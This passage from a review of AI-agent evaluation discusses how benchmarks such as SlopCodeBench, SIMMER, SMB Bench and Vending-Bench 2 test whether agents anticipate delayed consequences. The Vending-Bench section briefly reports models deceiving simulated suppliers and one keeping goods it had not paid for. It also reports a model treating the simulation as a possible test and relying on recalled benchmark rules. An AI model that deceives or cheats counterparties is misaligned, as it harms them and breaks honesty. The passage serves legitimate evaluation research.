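These results don't establish that the agents planned ahead, though. Between 54% and 66% of the attempts by Claude Code and Codex needed only one edit, with or without execution. Knowing how such code usually goes wrong may be enough to fix many of these bugs, without feedback or much foresight. The agents may also have remembered the published fixes. Lin and colleagues found that the patches written with and without execution were identical in only 24% of cases for Claude Code and 1% for Codex, which makes word-for-word recall unlikely. But an agent could remember the idea of a fix and write it differently each time.

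The feedback may also have been poor. Of the repairs by Claude Code and Codex that failed the official tests, 81–100% had passed the agents' own checks. Removing tests that miss the error does not hurt an agent's performance, even if the agent would rely heavily on better tests. An experiment therefore has to include more informative feedback as well as less.

### An embedded-software benchmark with four scenarios

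A benchmark from October 2026 covers most of this range. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write control software for a small simulated computer attached to simulated equipment. The five tasks, in order of difficulty, were to control a tank's level, a chamber's temperature, the pressure of a vessel with a door, the filling and heating of a mixing tank, and a filter that runs through timed stages.

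Reading the code is not enough to judge the chamber program, because it can apply the basic on and off limits correctly and still let the chamber exceed its 56-degree ceiling. The temperature responds slowly to the heater, so the program must switch the heater off early if the temperature is between 50 and 52 degrees and still rising. The brief describes this early switch-off, however, so passing depends more on careful implementation than on foresight.

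Seven models attempted every task three times in each of four scenarios, 420 runs in all:

- *Blind:* the agent submits once, without the tools for building and testing its program.
- *Self-verification:* the agent can build, test and run the program as often as it likes, then submits once.
- *Pass or fail:* the agent can also resubmit, and after each submission it learns only whether the program passed.
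- *Detailed:* the agent can resubmit and sees which hidden tests failed and how.

The table gives the number of passes out of 15.

| Model | Blind | Self-verification | Pass or fail | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
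| qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

Letting agents build and test their code raised the total only from 37 passes to 39, while giving them detailed results from the hidden tests raised it to 56. This is consistent with agents' own tests often missing their errors. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 4 runs when it had to find its own mistakes and 10 when the evaluator pointed them out. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the model can often repair a fault but struggles to build the tests that would reveal one.

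The scenarios with more feedback also allowed more submissions, so the effect of feedback is hard to separate from the effect of extra tries. An agent that passes 4 times in 15 would pass at least one of two independent tries about 46% of the time, even if it learned nothing from the first. That is close to the 8 in 15 (53%) that qwen3.5-35B-A3B achieved with pass-or-fail results. A fairer comparison would give the agent the same number of submissions without returning results, and grade the best one.

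gpt-5.4 came first in all four scenarios. Second place alternated between gpt-5.4-mini, in the blind and pass-or-fail scenarios, and qwen3.5-27B, in the other two. These two models were never more than three passes apart. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that 15 runs per model can reliably detect only differences of roughly 44 to 49 percentage points or more, so chance could easily account for the changes in second place. Even the rise from 4 to 10 passes has a p-value of about 0.07 on a standard exact test.

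Two details limit what the scores show about planning. The researchers turned off long written reasoning in all the Qwen models, which removed much of their opportunity to plan. Also, the rules for self-verification allowed one submission, but two of the small models reportedly averaged 6.6 and 12.7 hidden evaluations per run. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the one-submission limit is enforced.

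Still, gpt-5.4 passed 13 of 15 blind runs on recently written tasks, so it needed very little feedback to write correct programs of this size.

### Code that must meet requirements nobody has announced

In all of these experiments, the agent knows the requirements from the start and can rewrite its program until it submits. In a real project, a poor design may pass every test for months and become a problem only when someone asks for a new feature that it makes hard to add. Running the code cannot reveal the problem before then, because the code doesn't have to support that feature yet.

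*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems of this kind, with 196 stages in total. In one, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages ask it to support JavaScript and C++, to search by the structure of the code, to correct what it finds, and to support three more languages. An agent has to rework much of the tool at the second stage if it wrote Python's rules into every part instead of keeping the language rules separate.

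The agent starts each stage with its own earlier code but no record of the conversation that produced it. It never sees the test suite or its results. No model completed any problem. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of stages when every test from the earlier stages also had to pass, and 28.1% when only the new stage's tests counted. Across all models, the share of stages in which the main new features worked fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end.

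Poor early choices probably contributed to that fall, but the benchmark does not isolate their effect. Later stages may also be inherently harder, and larger programs offer more places to make mistakes. The agent can rewrite everything at any stage, so a bad design adds work but rarely creates a dead end. However, the agents seem to have avoided rewriting, since the proportion of lines they changed fell from 97.4% early in a problem to 29.5% late in it.

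Orlanski and colleagues also told three models to write a plan before coding. The code became less tangled, but the share of stages that passed every test dropped by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The models could plan only for the current stage, so this result is weak evidence about whether they can foresee later ones.

Orlanski and colleagues deliberately do not replace the agent's code with a reference solution between stages, because that would remove the link between early decisions and later problems. An evaluator could run the benchmark both ways to measure how much an agent's early choices hurt its later work. If the agent does much better from the third stage onwards when it starts with well-designed reference code, its own earlier code was making the later stages harder.

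*FeatureArc* (2026) follows a similar procedure with features taken from the histories of real projects. The agent extends its own code in one continuous session and does not see the hidden-test results.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks, varying how the requirements were delivered but keeping the requirements and final tests the same. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received all the requirements at once, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of what had failed.

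Agents scored lowest when they knew everything in advance, even though seeing the whole task should help an agent that plans. But the staged versions also divided the work into smaller parts and gave the agent a fresh turn for each, so an evaluator can't treat the difference between the conditions as a measure of foresight. Only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully correct after two rounds of failure reports. These were the stages the agents found hardest, but the figure makes it difficult to claim that such feedback can replace planning on larger tasks.

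As in *SlopCodeBench*, the agent keeps revising the same code and may replace earlier work. Feng and colleagues also sorted the 147 groups of requirements that arrive after the first stage. They judged that 42 continued a direction the earlier requests supported, but that the earlier information also settled the exact behaviour in only 16 of these. Another 85, more than half of the total, depended on information the agent did not yet have, so even a perfect planner could not have prepared for them.

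### A database schema chosen before the requirements are known

A coding test of foresight needs an early choice that later work cannot repair, and enough information for the agent to choose well. Designing a database schema, which defines the tables and what each one stores, can meet both requirements. Any information the schema has no place for is lost when the original records disappear.

Suppose a bicycle shop has six years of sales in a spreadsheet. Each row gives the date, the part, the price paid, the batch number, the customer's phone number and the name of the mechanic who served them. The agent receives a brief that describes the business:

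- The shop changes its prices every spring.
- Customers can return a part within two years and get back what they paid.
- Manufacturers sometimes recall a faulty batch, and the shop then phones everyone who bought from it.
- The shop may store personal details only for a purpose the brief mentions.

The first request is for a program that lists current prices and counts how many of each part the shop sold each month. The simplest schema stores the date and part for each sale and keeps the current price in a separate list of parts. A program that uses this schema passes every test of the first request, including the hidden ones.

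The evaluator then runs the migration once, copying the old sales into the agent's tables, and deletes the spreadsheet. The next requests arrive only after the deletion. One is for the refund due on any returned part, and another is for the phone numbers of everyone who bought from a recalled batch. An agent with the simplest schema can still add columns for the price paid, the batch and the phone number, but they will be empty for every old sale.

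In the reversible twin, the evaluator keeps the spreadsheet, so the agent can redesign its tables and repeat the migration at any stage. The brief, the requests and the hidden tests stay the same. In both versions, the evaluator tells the agent in advance whether the spreadsheet will be kept. A shallow version of the trap uses the same requests but puts refunds and recalls first, so the agent can already see that it needs the extra fields when it designs the schema.

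The agent can run code and write tests freely in every version. A ban on execution would be hard to enforce, and none is needed here because no test of the first request can reveal that a later one will need the price paid. The hidden tests would not reveal it either, as long as the evaluator returns results only for requests already made.

Three scripted schemas show how the test should score different strategies.

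| Schema | Spreadsheet deleted | Spreadsheet kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stores only what the first request uses | Fails refunds and recalls | Passes after a redesign |
| Stores every field | Breaks the rule on personal details | Passes after removing the mechanics' names |
| Stores what the brief gives a reason to keep | Passes | Passes |

Without the rule on personal details, an agent could pass by copying the whole spreadsheet, which is sensibly cautious but requires no foresight. The rule works only if the evaluator checks the tables immediately after the migration in the irreversible version, and not until the end in the twin.

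In a further condition, the agent sees all the requests at the start. If it still fails to store the price paid, it does not know how to design the database, and its failure in the main test is not evidence about whether it looks ahead. If it succeeds here but fails when the requests arrive one at a time, it knew how to store the price but did not anticipate needing it. Some agents will store the price out of habit, because shop software usually does, so the full set of tasks should include businesses with less familiar needs.

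The later requests must follow from the brief, or the test becomes unfair to agents that plan. Suppose the last request asked how many sales each mechanic had made. The brief forbids storing personal details without a use for them and mentions no use for the mechanics' names, so a careful agent would have left the names out. It would then fail, while an agent that ignored the rule and copied everything could answer.

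Unforeseeable requirements can greatly lower a planner's score. Suppose success depends on keeping three particular fields. A planner keeps each field that the brief points to 95% of the time, and a stepwise agent keeps it 30% of the time. Without a hint in the brief, both keep a field 30% of the time, by luck. If all three fields are foreseeable, the planner succeeds in $0.95^3$, or 86%, of runs and the stepwise agent in $0.3^3$, or 3%. If one field is unforeseeable, the planner's score falls to $0.95^2 \times 0.3$, or 27%. If all three are unforeseeable, both agents score 3%. Both would also recover in the twin, so the results would not distinguish the planner from an agent that never looks ahead.

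To check a task before using it, the evaluator can give several experienced developers the brief and the first request, then ask which fields they would keep and why. If most of them leave out a field that a later request needs, the evaluator should add a clue to the brief or drop that request.

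## Tasks whose consequences surface late

The agent in the bicycle shop cannot repair a bad schema once the evaluator has deleted the spreadsheet. Other mistakes can still be repaired, but they don't become apparent until much of the harm is done. An agent that relies on correcting mistakes after they appear can do badly on such a task even if it could undo every action, because the mistakes stay hidden for weeks.

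Suppose a restaurant orders 100 kg of vegetables a week from a wholesaler. The wholesaler can get 90 kg from its usual supplier and earns $3 per kg on them. It can buy the other 10 kg at a local market, losing $4 per kg, or deliver 10 kg too little. Covering the shortage earns $230 a week, and delivering short earns $270. After three short weeks, the restaurant cuts its order to 40 kg, which earns the wholesaler $120 a week. If the wholesaler then guarantees full deliveries, the restaurant returns to its old order three weeks later.

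| Strategy | Week 1 | After 4 weeks | After 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every shortage | $230 | $920 | $2,990 |
| Deliver short and never change | $270 | $930 | $2,010 |
| Deliver short, then offer the guarantee in week 5 | $270 | $930 | $2,670 |

After four weeks, an agent that delivers short is still ahead of one that covers every shortage from the start. If it notices the smaller order in week 4 and offers the guarantee in week 5, it wins the customer back but ends the quarter $320 behind the other agent.

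An evaluator can set the trap depth by choosing the delay. Let $c$ be the weekly saving from delivering short ($40), $d$ the number of weeks before the customer reacts (3), and $\ell$ the weekly loss after that ($110). Over $T$ weeks, where $T$ is longer than the delay, an agent that always delivers short gains

$$G(T) = cd - \ell\,(T-d)$$

compared with one that always covers. This turns negative once $T$ exceeds $d(1 + c/\ell)$, or 4.1 weeks here. With a delay of six weeks, the agent has to look 8.2 weeks ahead to see the loss. With a delay of ten weeks, delivering short comes out $70 ahead over the quarter, so the evaluator would need a longer test or a charge for customers lost by the end.

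### Kitchen errors that raise no alarm

Cooking plans show that feedback helps little when an error produces no signal. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. If a plan calls for chopping lettuce before picking up a knife, the simulator reports an *immediate failure*. If it calls for slicing raw chicken and then chopping salad on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds but the salad is unsafe. This is a *latent failure*, and it is irreversible because no later action can make the salad safe. Forgetting to salt a soup is also a latent failure, but the cook can still add the salt.

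No model produced error-free plans for more than 17% of the tasks. Depending on the model, 29–56% of plans contained a latent failure and 20–45% contained an irreversible one.

Lu and colleagues then compared several ways of running GPT-5.4. In one, called ReAct, the model saw the new state after each action. In another, it wrote the whole plan without feedback but was instructed to simulate each step and check for hazards first. The table gives the average number of failures per plan.

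| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Step by step with feedback | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Whole plan with simulation and hazard checks | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

Feedback almost eliminated the errors the simulator reported, but latent failures rose by more than 75%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra actions the model took while repairing its plan created more chances for contamination. An evaluator who counted only rejected actions would have concluded that feedback nearly solved the task.

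The improvement from simulating each step is harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort for the ordinary plans and at high effort with the new prompt, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. The prompt also named particular hazards, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables. The model averaged 1.13 latent failures per plan when it only tracked the state of the kitchen, and 0.55 when it only checked for hazards. Many of the original errors may therefore have occurred because the model didn't check for hygiene problems, not because it couldn't trace the consequences of its actions.

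### A wholesaler whose customers react weeks later

A buyer may have to learn from experience how quickly a restaurant will cut its orders after a short delivery, which is much less obvious than the fact that raw chicken contaminates a chopping board. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulator called SMB Bench around effects that, like the restaurant's response, are hard to know without experience. They describe it in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*.

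The agent buys fresh produce for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers, known as *accounts*. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the agent carries forward only what it has written in its notebook. It can search the business records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and edit the notebook before ending the day.

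The agent can also turn on *shortfall cover* for an account. The simulator then buys any missing goods at the local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Without cover, the account receives less than it ordered, and the wholesaler pays compensation of 5% of the value of the missing goods.

Bansal and colleagues ran each of six businesses under three conditions, which makes 18 tasks:

- *Normal:* short deliveries have no effect on later orders.
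- *Customer loss:* accounts that receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls cost two thirds of an account's volume.
- *Supplier shock:* accounts react in the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes much less reliable for orders placed from day 21.

Everything the agent can see on day 0, including the instructions and records, is the same in all three conditions, so it cannot tell whether its customers will react. Any difference in its behaviour between conditions must therefore come from what happens later.

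The agent's own choices also distort the evidence it sees. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show how many shoppers wanted the product. If 9,000 g sold on a day when the shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 selling hours, demand was probably closer to 18,000 g. An agent that orders based on recorded sales will run short and record low sales again.

At the end of the quarter, the simulator calculates the change in the value of the business. It deducts for accounts whose orders have shrunk, so an agent can't profit by neglecting customers in the last few weeks.

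The researchers screened 42 candidate tasks much as in the scripted-agent filtering described earlier. They kept a delayed effect only if the buyer could do something about it and a buyer who ignored it lost at least 0.25% of baseline revenue in at least four of the six businesses. Four effects failed, including a drop in supplier quality and a shorter product shelf life. The results therefore apply to delayed effects chosen because they matter, not to a typical sample of business events.

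### Three models beat a fixed rule

Three scripted programs provide reference scores. The *fixed buying rule* estimates demand from the last 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, and buys enough from the cheapest supplier to last until the next delivery plus a day and a half. It keeps no notes and never changes. It averaged a profit of $6,412 per quarter. A *scripted expert*, which follows wholesalers' usual practices and covers every account from day 0, averaged $10,795. A solver with access to future events averaged $16,923.

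Sixteen models attempted each task three times, and 859 of the 864 runs produced valid scores. Three models beat the fixed rule on average: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ($7,749), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ($7,703) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ($7,275). None of the three beat it in every run, and all 16 models finished at least $3,000 behind the scripted expert. The table shows average profits for these three, the rule and some of the other models.

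| Buyer | Normal | Customer loss and supplier shock | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $3,594 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $2,465 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,905 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $5,459 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10,331 | $2,941 | $7,390 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $12,741 |
| Grok 4.7 | $5,711 | −$9,939 | $15,650 |
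| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | $12,825 |

The fall is better evidence about delayed consequences than the overall average, because both columns use the same six businesses. Almost all of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the rule comes from the normal quarters, and it finished only $48 ahead when customers reacted. Gemini 4 Carbon trailed the rule in normal quarters but beat it by $2,289 when customers reacted.

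Gemini 4 Carbon's small fall could still have come from habit. By day 14 it had covered every account in both normal and customer-loss quarters, so it was paying for protection whether or not its customers would react. A buyer that foresaw customers might leave would do this, but so would one that always fills orders in full. Scores can't separate these two explanations because day 0 is the same in both conditions, which gives a planner no reason to start differently.

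### Writing down the cause and acting on it

Bansal and colleagues used the agents' notebooks to check whether the agents had understood why orders were falling. They examined 323 quarters with reactive accounts, played by nine of the models. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the agent's notes or reasoning linked falling orders to its own earlier short deliveries. In 12 quarters (3.7% of the 323), the agent also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing this down.

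Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters but did not act within three mornings in any of them. On day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed shrinking orders to outside demand, and it did not turn on cover until day 71.

The 3.7% figure understates how well the agents did, because an agent that covers every account at the start never sees its customers leave and so has no falling orders to explain. Two of the nine models mostly behaved this way. Gemini 4 Argon had full cover by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of its account products. A fairer measure of the gap between knowing and acting is the share of agents that acted promptly after writing down the cause, which was 12 of 69 (17%).

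The 21.4% figure probably excludes some agents that understood the cause but didn't say so. Most providers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, which omit a lot. In 91 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra wrote in its notebook why it had held back an order, but the summary left out the reason.

Bansal and colleagues also made a comparison that did not rely on written explanations. They measured how much each agent increased its cover between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters, then subtracted its increase in normal quarters. The difference averaged only 1.5 percentage points across the nine models, and no model's increase was clearly larger in customer-loss quarters. Claude Fable 5.1's cover rose by 13 points in customer-loss quarters, which would have looked like learning without the comparison to normal quarters, when it rose by 26 points.

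Buying decisions show a similar gap. Agents wrote down a sales forecast for a product in 136 cases, and in 107 of them (79%) they stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase, but broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

### Replaying the missed order

An agent may have a good reason to ignore a note it wrote to itself. When an agent runs a shop, for example, cash and storage are limited, and an extra crate of broccoli may spoil before anyone buys it. Before concluding that an agent failed to act on what it knew, an evaluator has to show that acting would have helped.

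SMB Bench can do this because it can restore the exact state of the business on any morning and repeat the same random events afterwards. Bansal and colleagues chose 50 cases in which a product had been out of stock for at least 25% of a week's opening hours and the agent had written a note to order more. The agents, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, had raised their orders in only 8. When the researchers replayed the episodes and placed the orders described in the notes, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3–2.7% of sales.

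In the simulator, then, the agents made good restocking plans but failed to carry them out. The paper reports no such replay for the agents that saw why customers were leaving and did nothing. For those agents, the evidence that cover would have helped comes from the screening, which confirmed that a remedy existed but not that it would still have worked on the morning the agent wrote its note.

Replay could also test foresight more directly. On a chosen morning, an evaluator could ask the agent to predict each account's orders for the next month with cover and without it, then run both versions. An agent that predicts badly cannot anticipate the consequences of its choice. If its predictions are accurate but it still chooses the option that loses money, it is failing to act on what it foresees.

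### Telling the agent how consequences arise

The agent in the locked-door example knew in advance which doors would lock, but SMB Bench deliberately withholds this kind of information. To do well when customers react, an agent has to notice that orders are falling, connect the fall to its own deliveries, judge that cover is worth its price, and buy it. Only judging the value of cover requires looking ahead. The benchmark therefore measures discovery and learning as well as planning, and a low score could reflect a failure in any of the three.

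Some agents seem to have waited for proof that shortfalls reduced orders. In both a normal quarter and its customer-loss counterpart, Grok 4.7 wrote that it had no such evidence and would leave cover off until it saw demand fall. This was harmless in the normal quarter. In the customer-loss quarter, the accounts it left without cover fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual volume. The agent was relying on reactive correction but failed to recognise this signal, and its notes on the last day still listed the customers' sensitivity as unverified.

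An evaluator can separate these abilities by running the same quarters with three different prompts.

| What the prompt states | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how customers react | Discover the effect, work out whether cover is worth buying, and buy it |
| That three weeks of 10% shortfalls will cost two thirds of an account's orders | Work out whether cover is worth buying, and buy it |
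| That it should cover every account from day 0 | Follow the instruction without running out of cash |

The prompt that describes the customers' reaction isolates planning best. If an agent fails with no information but succeeds with this prompt, it can plan once it knows the rules. If it succeeds only when told to cover every account, it probably didn't work out what the rule implied.

In the normal quarters, this prompt would state that past deliveries have no effect on orders. Cover often costs more than it earns there, so a planner should buy less of it. The evaluator can compare the cover the agent chooses on day 0 in the two versions. A large difference would be good evidence of internal planning, because the agent has not yet received any feedback. The evaluator should first use scripted buyers to confirm that the best choice differs between the versions.

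Bansal and colleagues tested a prompt that gave the remedy, but not one that described only the customers' reaction. In a separate training study, they told the open model Qwen3.8-27B to cover every account from day 0 and to keep stock low enough to sell before markdowns. On one business, this turned an average loss of $4,377 in customer-loss quarters into a profit of $6,239, but cut the profit in normal quarters from $13,193 to $3,847. These averages come from a handful of runs, and the two instructions changed together, so they give only a rough idea of what cover is worth.

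On another business, the model followed the instruction after further training and rarely cancelled its cover, but it still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter. It kept less than a day's stock although its suppliers took 1.3 days on average to deliver, so it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. An agent can consistently protect its customers and still fail because it hasn't planned the purchases and cash that choice requires.

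*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a supply-chain benchmark in which four models ordered stock for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. The prompt gave the models the costs and delivery times in advance and described six hidden problems that might arise, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. Sea freight cost $4 per unit and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and every unit of unmet demand cost $20, so an agent that anticipated a problem could cheaply avoid running short.

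Each week, the agent had to write down what it believed was happening before placing an order. The models identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But two of the four models finished with higher costs than a simple rule that ignored the warning signs and always restocked to a fixed level. Those two identified the problems slightly faster than the others. They also ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly, which suggests that they were overspending to prevent shortages rather than failing to respond to the problems.

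Even agents that know the rules can therefore diagnose a problem correctly and still fail to take the right action. They diagnosed problems correctly much more often than agents in SMB Bench, as one would expect if telling agents about the possible causes makes discovery easier, but the weekly display of symptoms and the compulsory explanation may account for much of the difference. Deb and Krishnan gave the agents only a verbal description of how likely each problem was to start and to last, while their best reference program had the exact probabilities. The agents may have made some costly decisions because they guessed these probabilities wrong.

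### What it means to lose to a fixed rule

Thirteen of the 16 models tested on SMB Bench earned less than a program with no foresight. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, four of the five agents tested also did worse than a simple rule for controlling stock.

FF-Replan's success in 2004 suggested that most of the competition's tasks did not require planning for failure. The same conclusion would be wrong for SMB Bench, where the scripted expert used only information that a buyer can see and still earned $4,383 more than the fixed rule. The solver's further lead is less informative because the solver uses information about random events that no planner could predict.

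The fixed rule is also a cached policy, because its designers did much of the planning in advance. They knew that sales understate demand when shelves are empty and that deliveries take time, and they built both facts into the formula. An agent that does worse than the rule may still be able to plan ahead, but lack this knowledge or fail to apply it consistently every morning for 90 days.

Ordinary buying errors seem to explain much of the difference, because 13 of the 16 models also trailed the rule in normal quarters, when customers did not react to short deliveries. All nine models whose purchases the researchers examined bought less produce than the rule, by 5% to 42%, and runs that bought less tended to earn less. Trailing the rule is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot anticipate delayed effects. The drop in its profit when customers react is better evidence, although an agent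 that often runs short in normal quarters will also lose more customers when short deliveries drive them away.

### Vending-Bench 2

The best-known business simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), is less informative about planning. An agent runs a vending machine by emailing suppliers, setting prices and restocking. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. This version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

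GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in late September 2026 with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's summary, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's balance.

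The final balance depends on bargaining, record-keeping and willingness to cheat as well as foresight. Andon Labs found that all three of the newly tested models deceived suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. The benchmark also has no equivalent of SMB Bench's normal quarters, so researchers cannot tell how much of an agent's lost profit came from delayed effects.

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November, although it came third on SMB Bench, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. The model recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a price sensitivity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible parts of a test, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. An agent that recalls the rules does not have to discover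 them, even if the prompt omits them. To test whether an agent can discover the rules, an evaluator has to change them from the published version, for example by altering how long customers take to react.

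## Ruling out other explanations of a pass or a fail

An agent can avoid traps without foresight by acting out of habit or from memory, as it could with Vending-Bench, whose rules are published. It can also plan well but fail because it misread a rule or typed the wrong door number. An evaluator can usually tell these cases apart by changing one more thing about the task.

### Habits that look like planning

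Psychologists have faced this problem with the *two-step task*, an experiment designed to separate planning from habit. On each trial, a person chooses option A or option B. Option A leads to state *a* with 70% probability and to state *b* with 30% probability, and the probabilities are reversed for option B. The person then picks one of two further options, each with a chance of reward that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

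Suppose someone chooses A, which rarely leads to *b*, but lands in *b* this time and gets a reward. A *model-free* learner, which repeats rewarded choices, chooses A again. A *model-based* learner considers where the options lead and switches to B, which leads to *b* more often. Researchers therefore see a sign of planning when rewards make people repeat a choice after a common transition but switch after a rare one.

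Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated several kinds of learner on this task. Planning did not earn more reward, since the model-based learner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations with the same result.

Akam and colleagues then simulated a simpler version of the task in which planning increases reward. Common transitions happen 80% of the time, and each state has only one option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-based learner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

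The simpler version also rewards a clever habit. An agent that Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue" treats the result of the last trial as a signal for the next one:

- After a reward in *a*, or no reward in *b*, choose A.
- After a reward in *b*, or no reward in *a*, choose B.

The agent acquires these rules by model-free learning and never predicts where an option will lead. Yet if it chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward, it switches to B, just as a planner would. Given the task's probabilities, these rules should earn a reward on about 60% of trials, and in the simulations the agent beat the ordinary model-free learners.

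A closer analysis can distinguish this agent from a planner, because only the last trial affects its choices, while a planner's choices reflect rewards from several trials back. A second agent is much harder to distinguish. It keeps a running estimate of which state is currently giving rewards, then follows a fixed rule of choosing A if that state is *a* and B if it is *b*. Past trials influenced its choices much as they influenced the planner's, however far back the analysis looked, and it collected about as much reward.

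Akam and colleagues separated the two by fitting a mathematical model of each agent to the choices, using 100,000 simulated trials per agent. They expect this to be harder with real subjects, who complete fewer trials and may mix strategies, and they suggest brain recordings as further evidence. With a neural network, researchers can similarly train probes on its activations.

Both agents have cached policies, like the fixed buying rule in SMB Bench. Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the published results on people, because people usually complete only about 200 trials and know the rules beforehand. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a language model, which may have been trained before the test on thousands of accounts of deleted databases and Sokoban boxes stuck in corners.

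### Changing the rules or the goal

Akam and colleagues propose occasionally reversing which option usually leads to which state. A reward in *a* then no longer means that A is the right choice, so the fixed rules stop working. A planner can relearn the links and carry on.

Several members of the team later tried this with 17 mice over 230,237 trials. Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) report in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* that mice behaved very differently when the links changed than when they stayed fixed, which suggests the two versions encouraged different strategies. Even with changing links, the model that best fit the mice's choices combined planning with habit.

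The usual sign of planning, an effect of the last trial's combination of transition and reward on the next choice, was also no longer detectable. This effect was weaker in a simulated planner too, because a planner that is unsure of the links treats a common transition as confirmation that it chose correctly. Changing the rules may therefore change a planner's expected results, so an evaluator who changes them should rerun the reference agents.

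In Sokoban, an evaluator could let the player pull boxes out of corners but make boxes stick permanently to marked floor tiles. The instructions would state both changes. An agent that avoids corners out of habit will miss solutions that put a box in one, and an agent that ignores the tiles will get stuck. A solver can confirm that the new puzzles need about as many moves as the old ones and have traps of the same depth.

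Changing the goal is often simpler. In the classic *outcome devaluation* experiment, an animal learns to press two levers for two different foods. The experimenter then pairs one food with illness, away from the levers, and later lets the animal choose between the levers without delivering any food. An animal that connects each lever with its food avoids the lever for the food paired with illness, while an animal acting on habit shows no preference. In software, the tester can move the building's exit and tell the agent where it is now. The agent's next choice, made before any feedback, shows whether it has worked out a new route.

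### Memorised tasks and new names

An agent may also recognise a task from its wording and recall a published solution. Researchers test for this by giving the objects and actions meaningless names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning tasks with their normal names and none with the names disguised.

Some newer models do well on tasks with disguised names. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, two of which have disguised names. But PlanBench is public, so a model may have trained on its disguised tasks too. An evaluator should generate new names for each test.

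Renaming also has to be thorough. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) prints a disguised Blocksworld prompt in which "stack" becomes "act3" and "on" becomes "pred7". A comment at the top of the task file still describes it as a blocks planning domain, which gives a model a clue that the task is Blocksworld.

An agent may do worse after renaming even if it was not remembering solutions, because ordinary names carry information that a planner can legitimately use, such as the hint of permanence in "delete". An agent can also pass the renamed version without looking ahead if it recognises the structure of Blocksworld and follows the usual routine of unstacking everything first. Changing the rules is a better control for this than renaming.

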